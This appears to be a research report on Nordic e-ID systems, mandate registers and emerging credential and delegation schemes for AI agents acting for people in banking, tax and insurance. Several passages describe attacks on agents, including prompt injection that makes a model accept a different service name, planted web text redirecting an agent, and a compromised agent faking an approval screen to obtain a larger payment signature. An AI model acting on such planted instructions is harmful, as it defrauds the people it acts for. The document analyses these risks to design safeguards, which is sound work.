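In Norway, Stø keeps a validation register of valid, suspended and revoked certificates for up to ten years after a BankID expires or Stø revokes it. Merchants must query this register, and the response must show at least whether a BankID is revoked, suspended or unknown. Stø also keeps a register of merchants and their transactions, which it uses to bill, notify holders, detect fraud and develop the service further. Under the terms, Stø and the merchant "may" make transaction data available to the holder, which is weaker than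 a right to see it. Merchants must also share login data with Stø's anti-fraud system, sometimes in real time, so Stø learns more about the context of a login than its Swedish counterpart does.

How a merchant connects to BankID for document signing also affects privacy. If BankID displays the PDF, its platform has to receive the whole document. If the merchant sends only a hash, BankID never receives the contents and cannot show them to the holder. A scheme therefore has to choose between keeping documents private from the signing service and having that service independently show holders what they are signing.

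### What is left without a person at the phone

BankID is designed for a human user, even in testing. According to its Swedish support page, developers cannot automate their tests even in the test environment, because someone has to type the security codes by hand. BankID recommends building a simulation of its service instead.

To log in to the insurer, an agent shopping for the holder from a data centre must get a QR code that changes every second onto a screen in front of her, and she has 30 seconds to scan it. A fraudster relays a code to a victim in the same way, so the technical checks cannot distinguish the two. If the agent instead forwards the link that opens the app, the IP comparison should fail, because the insurer sees the data centre's address and BankID reports the phone's. An agent running in the browser on the holder's own phone would pass, even if it behaved badly. The checks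 therefore depend on where the software runs, although the holder needs to know whether she can trust it.

Binding a signature to one transaction would still work for an AI agent, which can have its own key and sign a hash. The result is as hard to alter as any BankID signature. Norway's payment permission is a better model than free text, because an ordinary program could compare the amount and the payee with the principal's limits before the agent's key signs anything. Such a program is not open to prompt injection, unlike a language model that reads free text.

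Naming the relying party may work better for software than for people. A holder in a hurry often will not read the name on the screen, but a program can check every time that it matches the chosen service. This check has to run outside the language model, because an attacker could manipulate the model into accepting a different name.

The record would also last, but it would need to contain more. A BankID record today identifies the holder, the service and the time, and contains nothing about software except perhaps an IP address that belongs to a data centre. An agent with its own certificate would leave its own signature, but it is hard to decide what that certificate should identify. Digg requires issuers to protect e-IDs at levels 3 and 4 against copying, and a person exists only once, whereas a company can run a thousand copies of an agent at once. The certificate would probably have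 to name the company and the account rather than the individual copy.

When a holder types her code, she shows that she knows it, marks the moment of her decision, and has a last chance to stop. If a program stores the code and types it, the unlock is evidence only that the program reached that step, not that the holder consented.

Even when a person logs in, a single call to the Norwegian signing service can then sign up to 50 hashes. Digg, however, requires Swedish issuers to limit how long they can vouch for a holder before identifying her again. An agent working overnight would reach that limit, and if an issuer extended it to suit agents, its vouching would no longer show that anyone was present.

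For agents, the holder has to consent earlier, while she is present, by signing a mandate. The existing systems could record the mandate. In Sweden she could read it in the app and sign it like any other text. Norway's Approval service has a limit of 250 characters, which would leave room for little more than the agent's name, a spending limit and an end date.

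## Acting for someone else: the ban on sharing and the registers of mandates

The schemes in Norway, Sweden and Denmark all start from the rule that only the holder may use an e-ID, which excludes both human and software helpers. Norway's version is the strictest. Stø's May 2026 terms require holders to keep their password and codes secret from everyone, including relatives, guardians, the bank and the police. Stø may block a BankID if it has reasonable cause to believe that somebody else can use it, or if a "robot or similar software" performs tasks with it automatically or semi-automatically.

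Stø can end a holder's agreement more easily over use by a robot than over use by a relative. If a holder fails to protect her password, Stø can normally end the agreement only with four weeks' notice, and only if it has reason to think she will do it again. Use by a robot is by definition a material breach, so Stø can end the agreement at once. Lending a BankID to a son might also be a material breach, but Stø would have to show that it was.

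Staugaard sees no grey area in this agreement. That is true of handing over a password, but less clear when a holder logs in himself and then lets an agent work inside the session. The ban probably covers him even though he used his own BankID, because the agent is performing tasks "based on" it, as the clause puts it. The English text has "semi-automatically", while the Norwegian text in Fana Sparebank's copy has "tilnærmet automatisk", which is closer to "almost automatically". A browser that fills in a saved password might fall under the English wording, although Stø presumably does not want to block people for that.

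Sweden and Denmark have no robot clause in their common rules. In Sweden, BankID's issuer declaration bars holders from sharing their BankID or password with "any other person" and from storing it on a device outside their control. On a literal reading, a holder who runs an agent on her own laptop could argue that she has shared nothing, because software is not a person. That argument is weaker if the agent runs on a company's servers, because the company then has her password. Each bank can also add conditions in its own contract with customers.

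An agent would struggle to comply with Denmark's MitID terms, although they never mention robots. Only the holder may use the user ID and the means of identification. She may not disclose her PIN, hand over her code device, or store her password unencrypted on any device. If she is found to have broken the terms, the scheme blocks her MitID permanently and she has to register again from the beginning.

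### Why only the holder may use it

Banks explain the rule by comparing an e-ID to a passport. The Norwegian bank SpareBank 1 argues in *This is why you cannot lend out your BankID* that nobody can lend a BankID for just one of its many uses. A holder who lends it so that someone can pay the electricity bill also gives that person the means to mortgage her home. If SpareBank 1 discovers sharing, whatever the reason, it blocks both the account and the BankID. It gives the example of a customer who used a spouse's BankID to manage payments.

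The rule also protects relying parties. A signature is useful to a lender because the lender can assume that the person named in it is the one who signed. If holders could share their BankIDs, a borrower who regretted a loan could claim that someone else had used her BankID, and the lender would need another way to find out who had signed.

Staugaard also suggests a commercial motive, as he doubts that banks and insurers want endlessly patient agents scrutinizing their business. That may explain why nobody is in a hurry to change the rule, but the ban on sharing with relatives is far older than AI agents and there are other good reasons for it.

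A contract term cannot stop someone from taking a BankID by force. In *For noen går det skikkelig galt når de gir andre tilgang til* (Jakobsen, 2026), two law students at a legal aid service for women described a client they called Mina. Her former husband had raped and beaten her and held a pistol to her forehead. When he demanded her BankID, she did not dare refuse, and he took out several loans in her name. The police dropped the case because they judged him not criminally accountable. A mandate system would not have protected her either, since a man who can force a woman to give up her password can also force her to sign a mandate. But a mandate could leave out borrowing, and the record would show his name instead of hers.

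### What the rule costs

Kjørven and colleagues describe Norwegian banks that refuse or block a BankID when they suspect that a relative is helping the holder. Digipost, a digital mailbox, lets a user formally give a relative access, but she needs an e-ID at level "high" to do so. Once the bank has blocked her BankID, she can no longer authorize her relative's help.

Asking the bank for advice is also risky, because a bank may decide that an older person is unable to use BankID after a son or daughter contacts it about a parent, according to Digdir's *Kunnskapsinnhenting til KVU* (2026). A relative who phones the bank can therefore leave the parent worse off than one who quietly borrows the code device. About 189,000 adults living in Norway did not use an e-ID at level "high" to log in to a public service between January 2024 and January 2025, and Digdir assumes that they lack one. None of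 the organisations Digdir consulted thought Norwegian law gives people an explicit right to one.

Guardians have a stricter version of the same problem. Bits' *Regler om BankID* (2019) barred issuers from giving a BankID to anyone who had wholly or partly lost their legal capacity, and the guardian could not have one in the ward's name either. Danish rules lead to the same result, because only a person who can look after a MitID safely may have one, with no exception for people under guardianship.

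Parents can consent to a child getting a BankID, but this does not give them access to the child's services. Kjørven and colleagues cite the case of a mother who had applied to NAV, Norway's welfare agency, for benefits for her chronically ill four-month-old son, but could not open the application because it was on his own page. According to the newspaper that reported her story, NAV told her she could get him a BankID. The 2019 rulebook set the minimum age for a BankID at 13.

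Many people share their BankID. NorSIS, the Norwegian centre for information security, surveyed more than 2,000 adults for its *ID-tyverirapport 2025* (2025). About 22% had used someone else's BankID in the past year, most often a spouse's or partner's (10.4%) or a parent's (7.4%). The share was 31% in 2023. NorSIS regards the fall as real, but its size is uncertain because some of the questions changed between the two surveys. Nilsen (2026), in *Høyesterett bremser IT-innovasjon*, cites similar figures from 2021: about 20% of Norwegians had let someone use their BankID and 30% had used someone else's. Nilsen also points out that lending a BankID is a breach of contract but not a crime.

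The reasons people gave matter for anyone designing a mandate system.

| Why people used someone else's BankID | Share |
|---|---|
| The holder needed help using it | 55.8% |
| They trusted each other | 34.7% |
| Only one of them had access to a service | 18.3% |
| It was practical | 15.4% |
| It was hard to get a mandate | 7.7% |
| They did not know it broke the terms | 1.1% |

Respondents could give more than one reason for sharing. Almost nobody said they were unaware of the ban, so more warnings are unlikely to change much. Few blamed the difficulty of getting a mandate, which is some evidence against the idea that better mandates would end the sharing. But someone who is helping a confused parent tonight may never have looked for a mandate, and so would not have cited this difficulty. Mandates also don't address sharing by couples who do it because it is easy. Some people will probably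 give their AI agents a password for the same reason, even when a safer route exists, because it takes ten seconds.

Denmark has good figures on how many people need help with public digital services, but not on how many lend their e-ID. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hjælp til offentlige digitale løsninger* found that 24% of people who used these services needed help in 2022, and 18% in 2024. Nearly half of those who needed help in 2024 would have needed it even if the task had not been digital, so part of the difficulty lies in the tax rules or the benefits system, which an agent could help with.

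### How a mandate register works

Governments in several countries keep the ban on sharing e-IDs and separately record permission to act for someone else. The representative logs in with her own e-ID, and the service checks whether she may act for that person.

In Finland, the state runs one such register, Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, for many services at once. It works like this:

1. The principal logs in to Suomi.fi with his bank login or another e-ID.
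2. He enters the identity code of the person he wants to represent him, or the business ID if it is a company.
3. He chooses from a list of subjects, such as tax matters, sets an end date and confirms.
4. The representative logs in to the tax service with her own e-ID and chooses to act for someone else.
5. The tax service asks the register whether she has that authority, and opens his file if she does.

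Some authority does not have to be granted. The system can look up a parent's right to act for a child in the population register, and a director's right to act for a company in the trade register. When the representative is a company, it can assign the task to its own staff.

Denmark's equivalent is Digital Fuldmagt, on the citizen portal borger.dk. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Sådan kan du hjælpe digitalt*, a helper can use it to report a relative's change of address or see the relative's health records. The person who needs help signs the mandate with MitID or on a paper form. The paper option helps because the people who most need a representative often cannot sign digitally. Some authorities keep their own mandate systems, so a helper may have to use several.

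In December 2025, Digital Fuldmagt had about 3.3 million active mandates, 20% more than a year earlier, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Borgere der har svært ved den digitale kontakt med det offentlige 2025*. The number of people involved must be smaller, because one person can grant many mandates. The agency estimated that 16.5% of the population has difficulty dealing with the public sector digitally. Only 47% of that group knew that digital mandates existed, compared with 64% of everyone else. The agency does not think everyone needs to know about them, since a helper can start the process, but the principal must always approve it.

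In Denmark, a person with full guardianship can apply for a digital mandate on that basis, according to a government reply to Folketinget, the Danish parliament. Parents of some disabled teenagers between 15 and 18 have no such option, because the teenager is too disabled to grant a mandate but too young for a guardianship. These parents have to make separate arrangements with each authority. The agency promised to look for a legal basis to close this gap.

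A mandate also changes who can see what happened. MitID logs the services a holder has visited, but the holder has to turn on the display to see them. When a daughter uses her own MitID to act for her father, the visit should appear in her log and not in his. If she had borrowed his MitID, he could have found the login in his log. With a mandate, he depends on each service to tell him what she did there.

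### Norway and Sweden

Norway has no central register of mandates for private individuals. Companies have a good one in Altinn, the state portal for business reporting, where they can give an employee or an accounting firm the right to file particular forms, but Kjørven and colleagues found little like it for private people. In 2024 the government set aside 2.6 million kroner to work on a mandate system for public services, which would not cover dealings with banks or insurers. The researchers recommended a register covering both the public and private sectors. They also suggested that staff at a tax or welfare office could record a mandate that someone gives orally.

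Norwegian banks let customers give a helper access to their accounts, but offer few ways to limit that access. At many banks, the helper can see the entire transaction history and use all the money, and the owner cannot cap the amount or require a second signature for large payments. SpareBank 1 offers three levels. An account manager can do everything the owner can, a second level allows viewing and paying money in, and the lowest allows only viewing statements. A son who is meant to pay only the municipal fees therefore has to become an account manager, and he must also be a customer of the same bank.

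In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against a man whose former partner had borrowed money with his BankID. The court wrote that he could have used a digital account mandate instead. The secretary general of the Norwegian Bar Association answered that such a mandate would not have met his needs, and Kjørven pointed out that it does not allow the helper to pay electronic invoices.

People can also grant a future power of attorney, which takes effect when they can no longer manage their own affairs. Norway has no national register of these either. *Fremtidsfullmakt, en del av eldreomsorgen* (Andrésen, 2026) called for a study of a national system for registering or storing them.

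Sweden keeps separate registers of mandates for different subjects. The tax agency has its own list of representatives, and the eHealth Agency records powers of attorney for collecting medicines, which apply at every pharmacy. A Swede who wants help with both taxes and medicines has to grant a separate permission with each agency, but each agency can design its mandate to suit its own work.

### A daughter handles her father's tax and medicines

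Suppose a retired man in Denmark wants his adult daughter to correct his tax assessment and look after his medicines. She can request all the mandates she needs together on borger.dk. He approves them with his MitID, or signs a form if he doesn't have one.

To correct the assessment, she logs in to the tax agency's site, skat.dk, with her own MitID and switches to her father's file. Aabenraa Kommune's *Hjælp til fuldmagter*, a municipal guide for relatives, describes this step and states that nobody can be authorised to use another person's MitID. For the medicines, a mandate covering his health records lets her look up his doctor's decisions. If a pharmacy does not use the public register, her father has to arrange with the pharmacy for her to order from its website.

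Throughout, the services know they are dealing with the daughter. If she enters the wrong income, the tax agency can ask her about it. Her father can end her authority without changing his own MitID, and another official can check years later whether she had permission on that day.

In Norway, the same daughter would have to fill in different forms for each service, and she would probably be strongly tempted to use her father's code device.

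### Replacing the daughter with an agent

| Step | Daughter | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The father names his representative | He gives her identity number | It has no number to give |
| The representative logs in | She uses her own MitID | It cannot get a MitID |
| The service looks up the authority | It finds her mandate | It finds no entry |
| The representative makes a choice the mandate leaves open | She asks her father or uses common sense | It guesses, or follows text that an attacker has planted |
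| Something goes wrong | She can answer for it in law | Only a person or a company can |

The last row follows from the agent's lack of legal personality, so it cannot own anything, owe money or appear in court. The problems in the rows above are easier to fix, at least on paper, by naming the company that runs the agent. Finland's register already accepts companies as representatives. The 2019 Norwegian rulebook had a BankID for employees, with a certificate that contained the employee's name, the company's name and its organisation number. An agent's certificate could follow that pattern, naming the software instead of the employee. But the employee was a human being whose identity somebody had to check in person. And if the register recorded only that the company may act for the father, every agent the company runs could open his tax file.

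Altinn comes closest to solving this, because a company there can create a "system user", an identity for software such as its accounting program, and give it rights to particular filings. This suits software that sends the same VAT return every two months. A private person's agent needs more flexibility, and the accounting program's owner is a registered company that the tax agency already knows.

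The authority categories are a harder problem. A register entry for tax or health records is broad, and the father accepts that because he knows his daughter. He doesn't have to tell her not to change his bank account number while she corrects a deduction. With an agent, he would want to write that down, along with a price limit for the medicines and a requirement to ask before changing a prescription. These registers record subjects and end dates, and have no obvious place for such conditions.

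Staugaard wants an agent that can see everything he spends but cannot borrow or transfer money. SpareBank 1's lowest level of access, statement access, already gives a relative exactly that for an account. But the relative must log in as a customer of the bank, so even to read the account, an agent would need a BankID that can also sign for a mortgage.

Kjørven and colleagues propose another option for people with limited legal capacity, an e-ID that works only for certain purposes. The credential itself would contain the limits, so a lender would refuse it without checking a register. This approach is attractive for AI agents too, but changing the limits would mean issuing a new credential, whereas the father can change a register entry in a minute.

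Long before anyone solves this, agents are likely to start using mandates that were given to people. Suppose the daughter lets her own agent log in with her MitID, switch to her father's file and make the correction. She has broken the MitID terms, and her father agreed to let her read his tax file, but not her agent or the company behind it. The tax agency sees a valid login and a valid mandate. Norway's robot clause would give the issuer grounds to block her if it noticed that an agent had logged in.

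Even a register that openly accepted agents would have to change how people grant mandates. A daughter can sensibly request many at once because she knows roughly what her father needs. But an agent could request every permission it might use, leaving the father to approve one long list with a single button.

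## How AI agents are given credentials and limited authority

For years, software has acted for people online without using their passwords. When a calendar app needs to read someone's email, the email provider has the account owner log in on the provider's site and approve a list of permissions. The provider then issues the app a token, a short piece of data that gives access only to what the owner approved. These approvals use a standard called OAuth, which South describes as the main way for people to give AI agents access to consumer services too.

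An insurer could use it to admit agents like this:

1. The agent sends the customer to the insurer's login page.
2. She logs in there with her own BankID.
3. The insurer lists the permissions the agent has asked for, such as reading her policies, and she approves them.
4. The insurer gives the agent a token with those permissions, which OAuth calls scopes, and an expiry time.
5. The agent sends the token with each request, and the insurer checks it before answering.

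The agent holds a separate, weaker token that works with only one insurer, not the user's BankID. Norway's robot clause might still apply if Stø interprets "based on" a BankID broadly, since the token exists only because the user logged in. The insurer also has to build the service, and it gains little by helping agents find cheaper insurance elsewhere.

### A token for the person and the agent together

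This gets harder when the agent passes work to other software. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to data and tools. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which must then authenticate to the bank or email provider behind it. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised this second step, so developers often write their own solutions. If the server presents the user's token, the provider may see only the user, and the agent is again impersonating them.

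OAuth has an extension for this called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published in 2020. The server hands in one token for the person and one for the software acting for her, and receives a new token that identifies both. For Ingrid, an imaginary insurance customer, it would look roughly like this:

T = (subject: Ingrid, actor: her agent, scope: read policies, expiry: Friday 18:00)

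Without the actor field, the same token would be impersonation. If her agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the actor and the first agent moves into a nested field. Under the standard, services should base their decision on the person and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator can use that history, but a service that follows the standard will not refuse a request because an earlier actor looks suspicious.

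A service can rely on a token only if it trusts the issuer. South considers OAuth good enough inside one organisation's systems while the user is present, but less so when agents cross between organisations or keep working after the user has left. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) graded ten standards and other documents and similarly found that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but doesn't support longer chains. It also found that none of the ten covers an agent's identity from start to finish.

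A token may also reveal very little about the agent. MCP let any program register with a server and obtain credentials, which South calls a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. An insurer might learn that "client 4821" is acting for Ingrid without knowing who runs that client.

### Tying an agent to someone accountable

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several things that an agent's identity can refer to, including the trained model, which may be used in thousands of products; the configured agent, which is the model with its instructions and tools; and the workload, which is a single running copy. The most mature technology identifies workloads by giving each copy a short-lived certificate. Models, agents and workloads have no legal standing, so an identifier is useful to an insurer only if it can be traced to a person or a company.

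*AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) proposes a certificate that binds an agent's key to a natural person. It extends a certificate format that secure websites already use, and Wei deliberately leaves out what the agent may do. The proposal is an individual's experimental draft that expires in February 2027 unless Wei renews it.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, combines identity and permission in one certificate. In simplified form, the certificate is

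c = (a, K, P, C, h, m, t, s)

Here, a is the agent's identifier, K is its public key, and P is the public key of the person it acts for. C is a list of capabilities, such as payment or negotiation, h is a hash of the detailed policy, m is the most the agent may spend on its own in one transaction, and t is the expiry time. The person signs all of this to produce the signature s. A verifier checks the signature, the expiry time, and whether the capabilities fall within the policy.

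That is close to the mandate Staugaard wants for his agent, but the verifier must already trust that P is Ingrid's key. Banks in Sweden and Norway have linked a key or login to almost every adult, though their e-IDs have no field for a spending limit or a list of powers. An issuer of agent certificates could build on these e-IDs by having Ingrid log in once with BankID, as issuers of new e-IDs may do, and then certifying her agent's key. The agent would use its own key from then on.

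*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes checking the human operator and the program at the same time, and recording which agent belongs to which user on a searchable public blockchain. This would make agents easy to find, but it would also reveal who uses which agent unless the identifiers concealed people's names. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, proposes that agents do business through companies in a national registry, which would store the public keys of each company's management. It argues that the other party to a deal cannot telephone an agent's manager or have a notary witness its signature. The technical part is not new, since web browsers already check the identity of websites by following a chain of certificates to an authority they trust. People could sue the registered company, though this would be worthwhile only if it had money.

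### Mandates for purchases

Authorising an agent to make a purchase is easier than authorising it to handle health records or tax returns, because each purchase has a payee and an amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to authorise purchases. According to its documentation, today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so they cannot show that a user authorised an agent to make a particular purchase.

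In AP2, the shopping agent writes the *Payment Mandate*, a separate component called the trusted surface shows it to the user, and the provider of the payment credential, the card network and the merchant's payment processor verify it. A closed mandate is for one known checkout and contains a hash of the transaction. An open mandate is for purchases whose details the user doesn't know when signing.

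The trusted surface shows the user what they are approving, just as the BankID app shows a Swede the text she is about to sign. If the agent drew the approval screen itself, an attacker who controlled the agent could display 500 kronor and collect a signature for 5,000.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, is for merchants that have spent years blocking automated visitors and now want to let some in. The agent signs its web requests with its own key, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists. Each signature is for one merchant and expires quickly, so a stolen one is of little use. The signature shows the merchant that Visa recognises the agent, and the merchant can also receive details that help it recognise the customer. However, the signature does not show that the customer approved the particular purchase, which AP2's mandate is meant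 to show.

*Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026) describes how Mastercard's Agent Pay lets consumers authorise an agent to complete a purchase in controlled settings. In a pilot by Nordea, a Nordic bank, an agent bought a coffee tasting package on Priceless.com and charged it to a Nordea Mastercard. The purchase shows that the payment system can work, but because Priceless.com is Mastercard's own site, it is a weak test of how the system would handle a careless merchant or a dissatisfied customer.

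Vipps has chosen to require approval on the phone for every agent purchase. Vipps MobilePay's *Technical update June 2026* (2026) listed such purchases as coming soon. According to Vipps MobilePay's *Agentic commerce* documentation, which is still under development, support for them runs through the Universal Commerce Protocol. Google launched this open standard in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others, as Staugaard notes.

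In Vipps MobilePay's *Vipps payment handler*, the agent's platform sends the shop the buyer's phone number, and the shop creates the payment. Vipps then notifies the buyer, who by default has five minutes to approve the payment in the app. If the agent tries to buy something while the buyer is asleep, the request will probably expire.

The phone number and the customer token that could replace it identify only the buyer, not the agent. In the sample code, the payment description contains only the word "Order" and a reference, so if a shop copied it, the buyer would have to trust the agent about what is in the basket.

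| Credential | What it proves | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token with an actor | A person let this agent do these things | Services that trust the token's issuer |
| Agent certificate (Wei) | This key belongs to this person's agent | Anyone who trusts the certificate's issuer |
| AESP certificate | The owner of one key gave another key these powers | Anyone who knows whose key it is |
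| AP2 payment mandate | The user approved a payment | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Visa's signed requests | Visa recognises this agent | Merchants |
| Vipps approval | The buyer agreed to this amount | Shops that accept Vipps |

### A chain of delegations: the insurance errand

When one agent hands work to another, each step must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it, as Otsuka and colleagues put the rule. If G₁ is the set of actions the person allowed, G₂ the set the first agent passed on, and so on, the last agent in the chain may do only what appears in every one of them:

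A = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Time works the same way, because a permission cannot outlive the one it came from. If the grants expire at t₁ to tₙ, the chain ends at the earliest of them:

t = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose Ingrid wants her agent to compare home insurance offers and buy one for up to 5,000 kroner a year, but never to cancel a policy. She gives it until Friday at 18:00. Her agent uses a sub-agent to collect offers and, through a programming mistake, gives the sub-agent the power to cancel policies and a later deadline.

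| | Ingrid to her agent | Agent to sub-agent | What the sub-agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her current policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask insurers for offers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buy a policy | Up to 5,000 kroner | No | No |
| Cancel a policy | No | Yes, by mistake | No |
| Expires | Friday 18:00 | Sunday 18:00 | Friday 18:00 |

The mistake does no harm as long as somebody computes the intersection. The server that issues the sub-agent's token can do it, or the insurer can do it from the whole chain. Some designs build the narrowing into the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several of these, including one that uses a token called a macaroon. Each new restriction changes the macaroon's signature in a way nobody can reverse, so an agent can add limits before passing it on but cannot remove any.

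The insurer should still check for itself. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends that a service make three checks before any important action. The service checks the signature of the company that runs the agent, then whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and then whether the action is within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap. If all three checks pass, the service acts and sends the person a receipt.

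Ingrid's agent could still overspend. It might find two suitable policies at 4,600 kroner each and send both purchases at the same moment. Each insurer sees a purchase under the 5,000-kroner limit and approves it, so Ingrid spends 9,200 kroner. A limit in a token applies to each request separately, so somebody also has to keep a running total. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system from ChainIT, the company they run, that reserves the money against the limit before it authorises a payment. Ingrid's bank or card issuer could do the same because, unlike the insurers, it sees both purchases.

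A "never cancel" limit is also harder to enforce than it looks. Ingrid's current insurer will refuse a cancellation that arrives with the agent's token. But a new insurer may offer to move her existing cover, which means cancelling the old policy for her. If the agent accepts that offer while buying, her old policy ends without the agent asking to cancel it. To prevent this, her mandate would have to specify to the new insurer that the agent may buy cover but not transfer it.

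Asking for offers can also expose her personal data. An insurer may need her address and claims history to set a price, but an agent's permission to read those details is not permission to send them to five companies. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about documents, which an agent may be allowed to open but not to transmit.

### The EU wallet, Estonia and the Danish banks

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is an app for proving identity and sharing official documents. According to Stucki's *Trustable and Interoperable Digital Identities for Human and Agentic AI*, EU countries must issue one by late December 2026 and the private sector must accept it by December 2027. Glover's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* adds that insurers must accept it when they authenticate customers.

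The rules make no comparable provision for agents. Otsuka and colleagues classify the wallet as infrastructure for citizens, and the think tank CEPS (2026) describes the EU's identity, platform and AI rules as "centred on human participation". The amended eIDAS regulation lists powers to represent people and companies among the attributes that issuers should be able to check against official sources, which suits human representatives such as a daughter acting for a parent or a director acting for a company. A wallet holder could also sign a mandate for an agent, much as a Swede could with BankID, but the agent would have no recognised credential of its own to present with it.

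WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026) asks the EU to close this gap. WE BUILD is a large EU pilot for the wallet, and people from Google, Visa, Ericsson and Bosch signed the paper. Its example is an agent told to buy a certain model of shoe in size 37 for at most 100 euros, and only from a merchant that can prove it is genuine. The signatories want a common strategy, standards work on wallets and agents, pilots, and regulation only where strictly necessary. Several of them would sell the resulting products, so they have a commercial interest in limiting regulation.

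David Magård, one of WE BUILD's coordinators, told The Paypers that no European initiative was really leading on agent identity. He would use a planned business wallet to identify the companies in a purchase, the personal wallet to identify the human, and signed credentials to prove intent and delegation. Izertis' *Agentic commerce and digital identity* reports that a WE BUILD working group will tell the European Commission how agents affect the wallet.

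Estonia may be the first country to give AI agents official digital identities. Its prime minister announced the plan in June 2026, and Bloomberg reported in its headline that bots would get "legal rights". Ilves (2026) corrected this in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation*, writing that the plan does not make agents legal persons but would extend Estonia's existing identity and delegation system to agents that act for users. Finland's equivalent would be to let its register of mandates accept software as well as people and companies.

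Banks have started by giving AI agents access to information. On 21 October 2026 Danske Bank launched an MCP server, which it presented as the first from a Nordic bank. Business customers can use it to get information about their finances through ChatGPT or Claude (Kaae 2026, *Danske Bank giver kunder adgang til bankinfo via AI-agenter*). They need one key for the server and further keys for the bank's paid interfaces, as well as certificates, and they must go through an onboarding process (Stokke 2026, *Danske Bank lanserer egen MCP-server*). The bank's examples are balance overviews, analyses of recent transactions and cash-flow forecasts, none of which involves moving money.

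A week later, Coop Bank let private customers ask AI assistants about their investments (Zigler, 2026, *Coop Bank giver nu private investorer overblik over investeringer via AI-assistenter*). Finom, which offers business accounts, lets AI assistants only read account data for now and plans to add actions that the user approves (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026, *Finom lässt Claude und ChatGPT ins Geschäftskonto schauen*). The customer's AI provider processes the account data, so even read-only access sends a company's financial data to a third party.

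Read-only access is a sensible place to start, and it is most of what Staugaard wants from his bank. But each bank's key works only at that bank, so an agent that helps a family with accounts at three banks needs three separate arrangements. Bank logins worked in roughly the same way before the banks began to cooperate.

### From an instruction to a permission

The insurance errand fit easily in a table because I chose simple permissions. People usually give an agent a goal, such as "sort out my insurance", and the agent works out the steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang observe that different ways of reaching the same goal can require different permissions, so nobody can list the exact permissions beforehand.

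Researchers are trying several ways to set an agent's permissions. Some systems have a model read the task and choose matching permissions, and others wait until the agent has proposed a plan and grant only what the plan requires. In a third kind, the user sets standing rules about consequences, marking each kind of action as allowed, forbidden or requiring the agent to ask first. Standing rules look the most promising for ordinary people, since "ask before anything I can't undo" is easier to decide on than forty separate permissions.

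A model that chooses permissions can misread the request, and the cryptography will not detect the error. If a model decides that "sort out" includes cancelling, Ingrid will lose her old policy even though every token in the chain is valid. She needs to see an accurate summary of the permissions in plain words before she signs.

### Too many approvals

One safeguard is to ask the person for approval again. OpenID Connect has a method for this called CIBA, in which a service sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent waits. This resembles the Vipps arrangement. Otsuka and colleagues argue that such requests cannot keep up with agents that work on their own.

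If Ingrid's agent checked five insurers and asked for her approval three times for each, one errand would take fifteen approvals. One such errand a day would mean almost 5,500 approvals a year, about six times as often as the average Swede uses BankID. At that rate she could easily start approving requests by reflex, as South predicts, and her approvals would then protect nobody.

The usual remedy is to ask the user for approval only when something unusual happens. In ChainIT's design, the agent works alone within its limits, but the user must biometrically approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method. Loosemore similarly wants the agent to ask again before any unusual or irreversible step.

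Asking people fewer questions means they must grant broader permission in advance, though, and South notes that this conflicts with giving an agent only what it needs. I doubt any design avoids this trade-off, but a service can reduce the harm by letting people undo what the agent does. A slightly too broad permission matters less if Ingrid has two weeks to cancel the policy.

### A responsible owner and a badly behaved agent

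A lender uses an e-ID to establish who will owe the money, and other evidence to judge whether that person is likely to repay it. An agent's credential also identifies someone to hold responsible, but the lender has much less evidence for predicting what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and that an attacker can alter an agent's instructions without touching the credential. A valid signature can therefore accompany an action that nobody wanted, as Blackburn and colleagues also stress.

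*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an "agent identity document" that lists the agent's model and tools and how to check the output of each. The agent's identifier is a hash of that document. A stranger can then check that an answer came from the declared model and tools, but not whether the answer is good. If the developer replaces a tool, the identifier changes, so a mandate that named the old identifier would no longer cover the agent. A mandate that named only the developer would cover whatever the developer released next.

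*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests certificates about behaviour, such as how much autonomy an agent has or whether it deletes sensitive data after use. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that such a claim is true and belongs to the agent at hand. Car inspections confirm similar claims about cars, but an agent, unlike a car, can receive new instructions from the web pages it visits.

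These credentials don't help with an agent that doesn't present one. Loosemore warns that agents working in the customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer, and South notes that they bypass the controls services place on their programming interfaces. An agent with a BankID session in Ingrid's browser can do more today than one that identifies itself with a token, which puts honest developers at a disadvantage. Loosemore proposes limiting the action itself, regardless of who appears to be requesting it.

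### What the designs copy from e-ID, and the missing log

Agent credentials have adopted most of the cryptography of e-ID, including key pairs and expiry dates. In AP2, a closed mandate binds an approval to one transaction, and a trusted surface keeps the approval screen away from the party seeking approval. A draft on the IETF website also defines five graded trust levels for agents: "unknown", "registered", "verified", "trusted" and "critical".

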